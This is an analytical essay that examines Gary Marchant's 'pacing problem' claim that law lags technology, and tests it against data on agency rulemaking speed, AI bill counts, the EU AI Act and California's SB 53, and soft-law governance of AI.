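# Gary Marchant's pacing problem and its use in AI governance

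## What Marchant argued in 2011, and on what evidence

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can, and that the gap between the two is widening. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set it out in 2011 with fields like nanotechnology and genetics in mind, and it has since become a common argument about how governments should handle artificial intelligence. In Arizona State University's *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he said that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Most of the problems with Marchant's evidence start with the claim that the gap is widening. Supporting that claim requires a comparison over time, which is much harder than showing with a few examples that law is sometimes late.

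Several legal terms recur in this debate. Hard law means statutes, regulations and court rulings that a government can enforce. Soft law means standards, codes, principles and pledges that set expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce. Ossification is the claim that US agencies make rules ever more slowly because their procedural and analytical duties keep growing. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas periodic review only requires someone to re-examine a rule at fixed intervals. Adaptive governance is oversight in which officials monitor results and revise their own rules as the facts change.

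### The Pacing Project and its predecessors

The name comes from a research project called the Pacing Project. Braden Allenby, an engineering professor at Marchant's university, complained in Arizona State University's *Technology-management gap grows* (2007) that planners and designers were mostly unaware of the implications of new technologies. The university's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics had therefore paid him, Marchant and the ethicist Joseph Herkert to study how law and ethics could respond. The National Science Foundation later added $266,296, according to the university's *Keeping ethics on pace with high-tech evolution* (2009).

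Marchant, Allenby and Herkert edited *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book of thirteen chapters. Marchant wrote the second chapter, on the pacing problem, and the last, on remedies. Peter French, then director of the Lincoln Center, wrote a foreword about the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed some 1,100 textile machines in about three months. French predicts that if law and ethics lag further behind technology, the lag will "grow exponentially" until people see law and ethics as an antique, but he gives no figure for the lag.

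Marchant quotes earlier warnings about the lag and does not claim to have discovered it. In *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, wrote that technological change "is now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system". Marchant does not say which system, but the office meant the intellectual property system. It was worried about home taping, computer networks and whether software counts as a writing or an invention, and it told Congress to be ready to act again within a decade even if Congress acted at once. Marchant uses this warning about one body of law as a warning about law in general. He also quotes a 2003 analysis by Steven Popper of the RAND Corporation, who saw government facing a bad choice between responding faster, at the risk of ill-considered action, and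 keeping its old pace and becoming less relevant.

The most careful of the predecessors is the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorted the legal troubles that follow a new technology into four kinds:

- Legislators may need a special law to restrict the technology, or to encourage it.
- Lawyers may not know how existing rules apply, as when they wondered whether data in a computer could be a "writing" for the purposes of a will.
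- A rule may catch conduct its drafters never had in mind, or miss conduct they would have wanted to catch.
- The reason for a rule may disappear. When Congress passed the Radio Act in 1927, keeping stations off each other's frequencies was the only way to avoid interference. Later there were others.

Marchant adopts this list as four problems that may result when law fails to keep pace. His version is slightly narrower, since he mentions only controls on risk, while Bennett Moses includes government support for welcome technologies, such as subsidies for railways and insurance cover for in vitro fertilization. She also distrusts the image of a race between law and technology. She warns that speaking of law falling behind treats both as things "at a measurable stage of sophistication or progress", and she found nothing in the literature to justify that. She still thinks the image contains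 an insight, because new technologies do keep producing legal problems. But she found writers using it about railroads as well as the internet, so complaints about the lag do not by themselves show that it has grown.

### Growth on the technology side

Marchant's argument begins with growth statistics. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, held 606 sequences in 1982 and 108,431,692 in 2009, doubling about every year and a half. The number of internet hosts grew from 213 in 1981 to 541,677,360 in 2008. The cost of DNA sequencing fell 100,000-fold in a decade. Marchant also relies on Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. Moore later lengthened the period to between 18 and 24 months.

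The figures are sound, but a bigger GenBank does not by itself give a legislature anything to do. Bennett Moses had already explained that technology causes legal problems when it lets people do something they could not do before. In vitro fertilization, for example, created embryos outside the body, which older rules had not provided for. The electric can opener gave people no such new ability, and neither does a factory process that makes the same widget slightly faster or cheaper. Curves of cost and capacity combine both kinds of change. Cheaper sequencing helped make genetic testing common, and disputes over privacy and discrimination followed, but nobody can infer the number of disputes from the curve.

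The broader measures also grow far more slowly. Patent applications worldwide rose by 4.7% a year between 1995 and 2005, doubling about every fifteen years. Marchant infers acceleration by comparing the average for 1883 to 1959 (1.99%) with the rise from 2004 to 2005 (7%), but a single year is a poor comparison for a 76-year average. He also reports that the number of scientific journals has doubled roughly every 15 years for the last 250 years. Growth at a steady percentage adds more journals each year than the year before, so a legislature of fixed capacity would fall further and further behind. On that reading, though, the gap has been widening since the eighteenth century, so steady growth alone doesn't show that the crisis is new.

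### Delay on the legal side

Marchant contrasts this with the law. He argues that legislators write statutes as if circumstances won't change, and that the institutions that could correct those statutes are getting slower.

Marchant's textbook example of static drafting is smog regulation. In the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress imposed increasingly burdensome duties on states with too much ozone in the air, depending on how far they exceeded the existing standard of 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. Yet Congress had also ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the level and the way of measuring it, so the tiers of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and efforts to fix the regulations followed. The case illustrates bad drafting well, but it is an odd example of technology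 outrunning law, because it involves no new technology. The law became outdated because the EPA reviewed and changed a health standard more or less on schedule.

The Delaney Clause is a similar case. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that almost every food contained traces of at least one of them. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the text, and Congress did not do so until 1996. The law therefore stayed obsolete for decades, which is what Marchant says happens. But it was obsolete because it was too strict, and its absolute wording stopped agencies that had long been ready to adapt.

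The Microsoft antitrust suit is the better example of technology changing faster than an institution can respond. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington observed that it was judging conduct six years old, and that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". The judges added that firms and products are likely to have changed dramatically by the time a court can assign liability. But one long lawsuit can't show that courts are slowing down. That would require comparing the length of lawsuits over time, such as between 1970 and 2001.

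Marchant supports that complaint mainly by describing how the institutions work. Legislatures take up an issue only on rare occasions, often after a disaster, and may not return to it for decades. By 2008 every US environmental statute was past the date by which Congress was supposed to reauthorize it. Courts follow precedent to keep the law predictable. For agencies he relies on ossification, the slowing of their rulemaking, though he admits that researchers dispute both its extent and its causes. He considers it beyond question that the legal and evidentiary burdens on agencies have grown, and these are the supposed cause of the slowdown. His examples are the workplace safety regulator OSHA, whose rulemaking had slowed notably, and the car safety regulator NHTSA, which seemed to have nearly stopped making rules.

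Marchant then quotes fourteen statements by experts who think law is trailing technology, five on nanotechnology, five on the life sciences and four on information technology. They establish that the opinion was widespread, but they are not fourteen separate observations. One of the nanotechnology quotations is from David Rejeski, who wrote a chapter of the same book. Two of the life-science quotations, from 2001 and 2002, say that technologies are "outpacing the development of appropriate policies" and then give the same list of examples, so they read like one statement printed twice. People who work on a new technology are also the most likely to notice where existing law doesn't cover it, and have less reason to notice where an old rule worked well enough.

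### A gap without a unit

Marchant's argument does not require law to be slowing down. Each year new technologies raise questions that need a legal answer, and legislatures, agencies and courts settle some number of them. The backlog grows whenever more questions arrive than officials settle. If inventions multiply while Congress keeps its old pace, the gap still widens. This is probably the best version of Marchant's case, but he counts neither the questions nor the answers. He measures technology in transistors, DNA sequences and patents, and law in years per statute or lawsuit, with no way to convert between them.

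*Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, Rejeski's contribution to Marchant's volume, comes closer to measuring the gap because it uses units of time. Rejeski reports that American firms took 35.5 months to develop and introduce a product in 1990 and 23 months in 1995. For high-tech products, the time needed to reach the market fell from 18 months in 1993 to 10 in 1998. On the government side, he follows one hazard from warning to response. In 1992 an industrial hygienist wrote to the journal *Nature* that ultra-thin man-made fibers might endanger workers. In 1998 an article in *Science* asked whether carbon nanotubes were the next asbestos. The EPA began to enforce reviews of nanotubes before manufacture only after a notice of October 2008, more than fifteen years after the hygienist's warning.

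The fifteen years is a real measurement of a lag, the only one of its kind in either man's chapters, but it is a single case. Some of the delay came from ignorance rather than legal procedure, because government spent little on resolving the early concerns and some prominent researchers played them down. Rejeski also doesn't compare the figure with the same interval for an older hazard, such as asbestos, the obvious choice, so a reader cannot tell whether fifteen years was slow or quick by historical standards. He is wary of using Moore's Law as a yardstick, because many companies fail trying to turn better chips into products people buy, and he cites one estimate that technology affects the market at only half the speed Moore predicted. He concludes, fairly, that the distance between private innovation and public response "seems to be growing".

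In *S&T Challenges in the 21st Century*, his remarks to a 2002 science policy meeting, Rejeski borrowed the idea of "clockspeed" from Charles Fine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Clockspeed is the rate at which an organization can change its products, processes and structure, and in principle it offers a common unit for comparing a chipmaker with a ministry. Rejeski charted approximate clockspeeds for several industries and for government. He also asserted that industry and government had been much closer to parity thirty years earlier. The claim of a widening gap depends on that earlier comparison, but he cited no source for it.

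### Marchant's concessions

Marchant acknowledges that delay can be useful, because rules that come too early may "lock in" an inferior technology. For example, he says that attempts to regulate nanotechnology at the time would probably have been premature, because nobody knew its direction or risks or could define it properly. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound, because nanotechnology is one of his leading examples of law falling behind and supplies more than a third of his expert quotations.

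Marchant also grants that courts sometimes get ahead of science, as when juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before researchers had adequate data. He grants that stable law has value in itself, too, and quotes Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, who wrote in 1967 that keeping fully in pace with science is not the law's function.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the worry about early rules much further than Marchant did. It describes a recurring pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a breakthrough provokes wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects incumbents and soon turns brittle. It proposes relying instead on the common law, the general body of judge-made rules that already applies to everyone. The ozone ladder and the Delaney Clause both fit this account fairly well, since in each case Congress wrote something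 too specific and then left it in place. The Microsoft case fits badly, because antitrust law is about as general as statutes get and the judges applying it were still six years late. Bennett Moses takes a middle position, arguing that common law rules are flexible, because judges can stretch them to new facts or refuse to, but that they can also fossilize.

Marchant argues that his counterexamples do not undermine the general point, and that the lag is "substantial", "generic" and "novel" for foundational technologies such as biotechnology and computing. His cases show that the lag is substantial, but they are much weaker evidence that it is generic or novel.

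### Slowing technology or speeding up law

If the gap is real, there are two ways to narrow it. Marchant thinks the first, slowing or stopping technology, is "highly unlikely". He writes that history shows this, especially where a technology has economic, psychological or military value, though he gives no historical examples at that point. His closing chapter treats the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should hold back a new technology until its safety is reasonably assured, as the main way to slow technology deliberately. He acknowledges a European study of fourteen hazards, including asbestos and leaded gasoline, where governments had ignored early warnings. But he objects that the principle has dozens of wordings, none of which specifies how much evidence of harm should trigger action or how much risk is acceptable. Delay can also cause harm if the technology would have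 cleaned up pollution or treated cancer. He wants "some reasonable precaution" but doubts that it is enough on its own.

That leaves speeding up law, for which his earlier chapter lists nine possible mechanisms:

- quicker rulemaking, such as the direct final rule, which an agency issues without prior public comment and withdraws if substantial objections come in
- self-regulation by industry under an agency's supervision, as in the environmental covenants of the Netherlands
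- new statutes on single subjects, such as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998
- specialized technology courts, which Michigan and Maryland had taken steps to set up
- sunset clauses
- periodic reviews
- independent bodies such as ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names
- adaptive management, a method from ecology in which managers keep adjusting policy in response to feedback
- principles-based regulation, in which the regulator states general duties and firms work out the details

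Marchant offers these as suggestions, and he says the worth of several remains to be evaluated. The results he does report are mixed. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles, and it reviewed the program every two years. The reviews let the state adjust to what manufacturers could build, but they also led to repeated delays, uncertainty and strategic behavior.

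In the last chapter Marchant groups the remedies into three types: adaptive governance, soft law and institutional reform. Adaptive governance includes sunset clauses and a proposal by Kenneth Abbott, another contributor, for an international framework treaty that would start with almost no rules and add them in stages. The obstacle to adaptive governance is administrative law, which requires agencies to set their policies in final rules and repeat the whole procedure to change them. Marchant quotes the legal scholar J.B. Ruhl, who says that adopting adaptive management may be an agency's dream, but "practicing it is a nightmare".

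Marchant also advises care before writing special laws for each new technology, since broader laws may age better. The alternative is usually called technology-neutral law, which addresses a harm or a kind of conduct rather than a particular technology. Bennett Moses uses car safety to show the limits of this approach. A law requiring anti-lock brakes favors one device. Requiring a certain stopping distance is fairer, but it would still penalize a future car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A duty to preserve human life would avoid that problem but would give manufacturers no guidance on what to build. She proposes that the legislature set a fairly general goal and let an expert agency write and update the details, because agencies usually move faster than legislatures. Marchant describes those same agencies as ossified, so the two disagree about which part of the system can still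 adapt.

Some proposals called for institutional reform. Rejeski wanted every oversight agency to have an early warning officer, with a staff of three or four, who would brief the agency's head every month. Others proposed new regulators that could weigh social and ethical effects along with health and safety.

Soft law bypasses the agencies, and Marchant thought it would be necessary for many technologies, at least at first. Companies and officials can cooperate on it, adopt or revise it quickly, and try several versions at once, and governments can later make what works binding. He also noted that self-regulation raises concerns about accountability and gives the public little say. Brian Rappert, who examined codes of conduct for the book, found that they had yet to do much good in practice, though people might learn something from drafting them.

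## How far AI law lags, and how the lag is measured

Marchant admitted that researchers dispute ossification, which is also the easiest part of his argument to test. A US agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then publishing a final version. Both versions appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, so anyone can count the days between them.

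### Timing the agencies

Stephen Johnson, a law professor who had often cited the ossification literature, checked it against the EPA's record in *Ossification's demise?* (2008), which examined the rules the agency completed from 2001 to 2005. On average, they became final 1.5 to 2 years after they were proposed, compared with the three to five years usually given in the literature. Review by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office often blamed for delay, did not seem to lengthen this stage, but fewer than 4% of the rules were important enough to be reviewed. Johnson also warned that ossification could itself lower the average if it led the agency to avoid its most contentious rules.

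Courts are also often blamed for the lag. *Ossification Revisited* (Jordan, 2000) examined 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent rules back to agencies. In only five did the agency fail to recover its original policy in whole or in part. But agencies took seventeen months on average to finish their work after a court returned a rule, according to a study cited in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* (Daugirdas, 2005).

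The largest tests come from Jason and Susan Yackee of the University of Wisconsin, whose *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data from every active federal rule-writing agency. In his review of the paper, *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese counts 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006. Agencies finished most of them well within two years. They finished rules that went through OMB review sooner than others, even after the Yackees controlled for deadlines and budgets. The effect reversed only for the minority of rules that had already taken about 21 months.

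A later chapter by the same pair, described in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013), reported a median time of twelve months from proposal to final rule. The median was ten months in 1987 and stayed between nine and thirteen for the next twenty years. This stability counts against the idea that agencies were still slowing down in the years before Marchant wrote. But ossification supposedly set in during the 1970s, and the data start in the 1980s, so they cannot show whether rulemaking slowed before then.

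Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected 2,718 final rules issued by the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the EPA dates only from 1970. The department's output of rules rose by more than half after 1975, and the share of proposals that became final barely changed, from 89% to 88%. But the share of rules finished within 200 days of the proposal fell from about 80% before 1976 to about 40% afterwards.

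The Yackees play down the slowdown. Most of the later rules still took less than a year, and only seventeen in the dataset took five years or more. They also argue that agencies now explain themselves better, citing the National Park Service, whose average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. These are fair points about whether the slowdown did any harm, but Marchant's premise is about change over time, and the drop from 80% to 40% strongly supports it.

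Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objects that the Yackees started measuring too late. He cites a study of ninety EPA rules by Wendy Wagner and colleagues, in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing a proposal and only 1.5 years finishing the rule. Applying the same ratio to the Interior Department, he guesses that most of its rules really took six to eight years. That comparison is weak because Wagner's team studied standards for toxic air pollution, while Interior's rules cover things like hunting and grazing on federal land. His stronger objection is that ossification affects only high-stakes rules, about a hundred a year, so an average over thousands of routine rules will hide it.

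Pierce calls the difference between the Yackees' two periods "relatively small", even though it is the best number for his own side. He also dates the problem to well before 1975 and says that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 partly relieved it. If he is right, rulemaking has been slow for a long time, which supports the ossification thesis but not the claim that the gap between law and technology is growing because agencies keep getting slower.

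There is evidence that high-stakes rules have recently taken longer. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average over two decades, but 3.4 years in 2015 and 3.8 in 2016. OSHA's rules averaged 12.5 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), drawing on the same data, reports that the EPA took almost four years for an economically significant rule. Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation, and its 2016 figure covers less than half the year. An average by year of completion may also rise simply because an outgoing administration is finishing its oldest rules. Much of the difference from Johnson's figure probably arises because Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda, while Johnson counted from the formal proposal.

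Agencies can also skip the usual procedure. *Federal Rulemaking*, a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 128 major rules that agencies issued by expedited routes between January 2013 and January 2025. Fifty-five of them dealt with COVID-19, so supposedly ossified agencies issued dozens of major rules in about two years during an emergency.

### Counting AI bills

American states have moved sooner on AI than the federal government, and most attempts to measure their activity count bills. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) takes its 2025 figures from MultiState, a government relations firm. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* gives fewer than 200 state AI bills for 2023. The firm's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025, so the number of bills nearly doubled in a year while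 the number of laws rose by 45%.

In 2026, states proposed more AI bills but enacted fewer AI laws in the first half of the year than in the same period of 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date a year earlier. Tech Policy Press counts 159 laws for all of 2025 and MultiState counts 144, because people disagree about what qualifies as an AI law. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, described state AI regulation as expanding in 2026, which was clearly true of proposals but less clearly true of new laws.

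Engine reports that bills proposing broad frameworks lost ground to bills with narrow rules on particular products. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly a hundred bills on chatbots alone. Colorado enacted a broad framework, a law against algorithmic discrimination, in May 2024 and then postponed it until at least June 2026.

These counts are good evidence that legislators have noticed AI, but they don't reliably show whether the lag is long or short. A hundred laws on fake campaign videos don't help someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm, and one well-drafted statute could do more than all of them. Measuring the lag requires following particular laws.

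### Two timetables

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on April 21, 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether someone will reoffend. It did not define general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how negotiators were still fighting over such models in the last weeks of talks. They reached a deal in December 2023 that included a chapter on general-purpose models.

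The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Bans on a few practices applied from February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, though the Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

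Emborg treats the missing definition as proof of a pacing problem because the drafters had not anticipated large language models. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, since June 2020, ten months before the proposal. The drafters overlooked a product already on the market, so a faster procedure alone would not have prevented the omission.

Her figures on adoption are a better argument. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, a law proposed on the day Facebook launched would have been in force before the site had 100 million users, while one proposed on the day ChatGPT launched would have come into force more than three years after it reached that number. Three hand-picked products do not establish a trend,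 but the time a product takes to reach mass use can at least be compared directly with the time a law takes to pass, unlike Marchant's counts of DNA sequences and transistors.

California was much quicker, at least when measured from the introduction of SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on January 7, 2025, and added its main duties in July. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires the largest frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois as the other states with laws of this type. But SB 53 was a second attempt. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill,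 SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom had vetoed it that September.

### One lag from three starting points

Computing a lag from these dates requires choosing a starting event. The table below dates the first product to the release of ChatGPT and the first bill to each law's own first draft. It dates the first documented harm to June 22, 2023, when a New York judge fined lawyers who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Each lag ends on the day the law's duties began to apply.

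| Starting point | EU duties for general-purpose models (August 2, 2025) | California's SB 53 (January 1, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First product (November 30, 2022) | 32 months | 37 months |
| First bill (April 21, 2021; January 7, 2025) | 51 months | 12 months |
| First documented harm (June 22, 2023) | 25 months | 30 months |

The choice of starting point can double the EU's measured lag and triple California's, and it also changes which of them was faster. The EU was five months faster when the lag is measured from the product or the harm, but California was more than four times faster when it is measured from the bill, mostly because the EU began work before ChatGPT existed. Measuring from the bill therefore makes the EU look slow for starting early, which is a good reason to distrust that starting point.

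The other choices are hardly firmer. If the first product is GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT, both lags grow by about two and a half years. If SB 1047 counts as California's first bill, the state's 12 months become 23. The choice of harm is the least firm of the three. Invented court cases are a real harm, but SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people in one incident. Nobody had documented such a catastrophe when the law took effect, so measured against the harm it targets, SB 53 was early and has no lag. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardized, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. That would let people agree on when a harm was first recorded, but not on which harm a law was supposed to prevent.

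The lag in months is also a poor measure of how far the technology moved in that time. Even a large advance doesn't necessarily make a law obsolete. A duty to publish a safety framework still applies when models get stronger, but a rule written around one particular ability could be out of date within months.

### Whether existing law already applies

All of these measurements assume that no law applied until the new one arrived, which critics of the pacing problem deny. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the general rules on injury, contract and crime suit AI as well as they suited earlier inventions: "Fraud is still fraud." On this view, the lag for most AI harms is close to zero, and looks long only because people count from the invention to the first statute with "AI" in its title.

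*The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, reports more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents on AI governance. This total has the same defect as the count of state bills, because it mixes binding rules with advisories and notices, many of which are soft law. Rinehart's cases are more persuasive. The Justice Department won against Meta over bias in housing advertisements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over an unfair algorithm, both without needing an AI statute.

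Writing in early 2025, Rinehart also cited an ongoing FTC investigation into the dealings of Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. An investigation is weaker evidence than a court victory or a settlement because it can end without any finding.

However, old law can also be slow to provide a remedy. The facial recognition company Clearview AI built its database from billions of photographs that it copied from sites like Facebook. Illinois had passed a biometric privacy law in 2008, so in principle there was no lag. *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, people sued, and the resulting $50 million settlement came before a federal court for a ruling in May 2025. The time from exposure to remedy was more than five years, longer than any lag in the table. Sometimes old law also needs to be amended. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a California bill, AB 1008, that amended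 the state's privacy act to clarify that it covers personal information in the output of AI systems.

*Law Proofing the Future* also relies on the idea of ossification. It argues that agencies increasingly avoid rulemaking and govern through informal guidance, so rules tailored to a technology will become outdated. Its main source for this is a 1992 article. But the Interior Department's output of rules rose during the supposedly ossified years, and Yackee and Yackee cite a study of five other agencies from 1996 to 2006 that found only eight significant guidance documents for every 100 binding rules. The case for general law may still be right, but this part of it rests on a claim that has found little support when tested.

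Ramzanali and Lenhart give the best reply to the critics. They accept that officials can apply old laws to AI, but they think this is the problem. "Regulatory debt" builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes and industries, much as "technical debt" builds up when programmers ship hasty code that makes every later change harder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the two sides ended the restriction within weeks through informal negotiations. This was quick, but export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, and the episode left no public standard that the next developer could follow.

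Law can be bad even when the lag is short, and a measure of speed alone will miss this. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to write rules on safety testing, competition and data protection, and to create an expert agency to enforce them. One weakness of their metaphor of regulatory debt is that nobody can quantify the debt, just as nobody can quantify Marchant's gap. The metaphor also depends on purpose-built law being better, but the high-risk part of the EU's AI Act, which is purpose-built, was facing postponement before it applied.

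### Whether "keeping up" is the right question

Some scholars reject the idea of a race between law and technology. Meg Leta Jones, in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), objects to the usual story in which a technology arrives and law reacts to it. In her account, law also helps define a technology, because people argue over how to describe it before they agree on which rules apply. The EU's dispute over general-purpose AI models fits this account well. It was partly a legal choice whether to treat such a model as a product in its own right or as a component of other products, and developers' duties depended on that choice.

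Bennett Moses, who also distrusts the image of a race, would ask which existing rule no longer fits, and why. For AI, this is more useful than measuring a single lag. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, nearly every state has banned nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, because the harm is obvious and the rule is easy to state. Algorithmic bias has proved much harder to regulate, despite almost a decade of attention. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which cannot be satisfied at the same time, so a legislature has to choose among them however fast it works.

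## Soft law for AI, and the charge that it excuses inaction

Marchant has developed soft law for AI further than any of the other remedies he listed in 2011. In 2017 Elon Musk called on governments to regulate AI as they do food, drugs, aircraft and cars. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, answered that no comprehensive regulation would arrive for some time, unless a disaster provoked it. He gave other reasons besides the pacing problem. AI cuts across many industries and agencies, and it raises concerns, such as biased algorithms and mass unemployment, that he thought no existing agency had the authority to handle. Its risks are uncertain, and governments don't want to hold back their own companies in an international race.

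Most of these reasons would apply even if AI developed slowly. An agency with no authority over biased algorithms doesn't gain it by having more time. Marchant's forecast has held for Congress, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act 27 months after his paper, without a disaster to prompt it.

### A second-best approach and how to make it bind

Marchant calls soft law "second-best" because nobody has to obey it. Responsible companies comply and the others ignore it. Vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and a company can adopt a code just to look as if it is dealing with a problem. A code also doesn't reassure the public as a regulator would. He accepts these weaknesses because he thinks soft law is often "the only game in town", at least at first. It can also cover concerns outside any agency's mandate and apply across national borders.

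His solution is indirect enforcement. In the 2019 paper and a later essay, Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he suggests several ways to do it:

- Insurers could refuse liability cover to companies that don't manage AI risks properly, as some did with nanotechnology.
- Journals could reject papers from researchers who ignore agreed standards. Leading journals already do this for stem cell research.
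- Funders could attach similar conditions to grants.
- Business partners could demand certification before signing a contract. Marchant's colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez discusses the use of purchasing power, public and private, in The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022).
- Courts could treat a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires.
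- The FTC could take action for deception against a company that publicly adopts a code and then breaks it.

Lawsuits and FTC actions are hard law, and insurers care about AI risks largely because courts can award damages. Much of the force Marchant wants to give soft law therefore has to come from the legal system he considers too slow. Journals and funders have power of their own, but mainly over academics, because a company that trains its own models and sells access to them doesn't need a journal to accept its papers.

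Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) named the improved version of soft law in *Soft Law 2.0*. In their summary for the OECD, also titled *Soft law 2.0*, they say that designers should build incentives and means of implementation into a program from the start, such as staff training, a budget, a committee or outside checks. Otherwise, they warn, people may see the program as mere "ethic-washing". They also admit that industry's use of soft law is "in a state of crisis" after scandals at major companies.

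By 2024 Marchant had become harsher about legislatures. In an ASU News interview, *Exploring the intersection of law and technology*, he called Congress "institutionally incapable" of providing an effective legal framework for AI, and said nobody should want it to try, because any statute would be obsolete "by the time the ink dries". He expected the courts to settle the legal questions over several years. But he also said that any technology will have some soft law and some hard law, and that he was using self-driving cars to study how the two work together.

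These statements are compatible if the hard law comes from courts, agencies and states. But the remark about the ink is too strong for a law like California's SB 53, because its duty to publish a safety framework still applies when models change. Relying on courts is also odd if the concern is speed, since courts are slow, as Marchant's own Microsoft example showed.

### What the inventory counted

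Marchant and Gutierrez also tried to count the soft law programs for AI. Gutierrez explained in Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021) that they searched across all issues, institutions and jurisdictions for programs that met their definition of soft law, dealt with the governance of AI and had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634, the earliest from 2001. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, about 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. The public sector had created 36% of them, so soft law for AI is more than self-regulation by industry.

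Only about 30% of the 634 programs publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure may overstate enforcement, because a training course or an internal committee was enough to count, and the researchers coded what each program promised rather than what anyone did afterwards. On the other hand, 54% of the programs were recommendations or strategies, and many documents of that kind give a company nothing specific to comply with. Another 25% were statements of principles. Only 16 programs were certification schemes or other voluntary programs that an organization could join.

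There are so many programs that a company can't easily tell which of them overlap or conflict. Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach had proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee to track and score the programs, although Marchant left open who would pay for it. The inventory also stops almost three years before ChatGPT was released, so it leaves out the pledges that matter most for today's leading developers.

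### Voluntary pollution programs

Evidence on whether voluntary programs change behavior goes back much further in environmental policy. In the 2011 book that Marchant and colleagues edited, Kathleen Waugh and Marchant reviewed several American examples. The best known is the EPA's 33/50 program, which began in 1991. The agency asked roughly 8,100 businesses to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It threatened no penalties and offered mainly good publicity. About 1,300 facilities took part, and releases fell by 56% between 1988 and 1995.

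Both targets were met, but not all of the reductions were due to the program. The EPA measured from 1988, three years before the program started, and included reductions by companies that never joined. Companies also had a separate reason to cut back, because federal rules made them report their releases of these chemicals and they could avoid reporting by using less. The best evidence that the program had an effect is that participants reported about 30% more work on preventing pollution at its source for the 33/50 chemicals than for other reportable chemicals.

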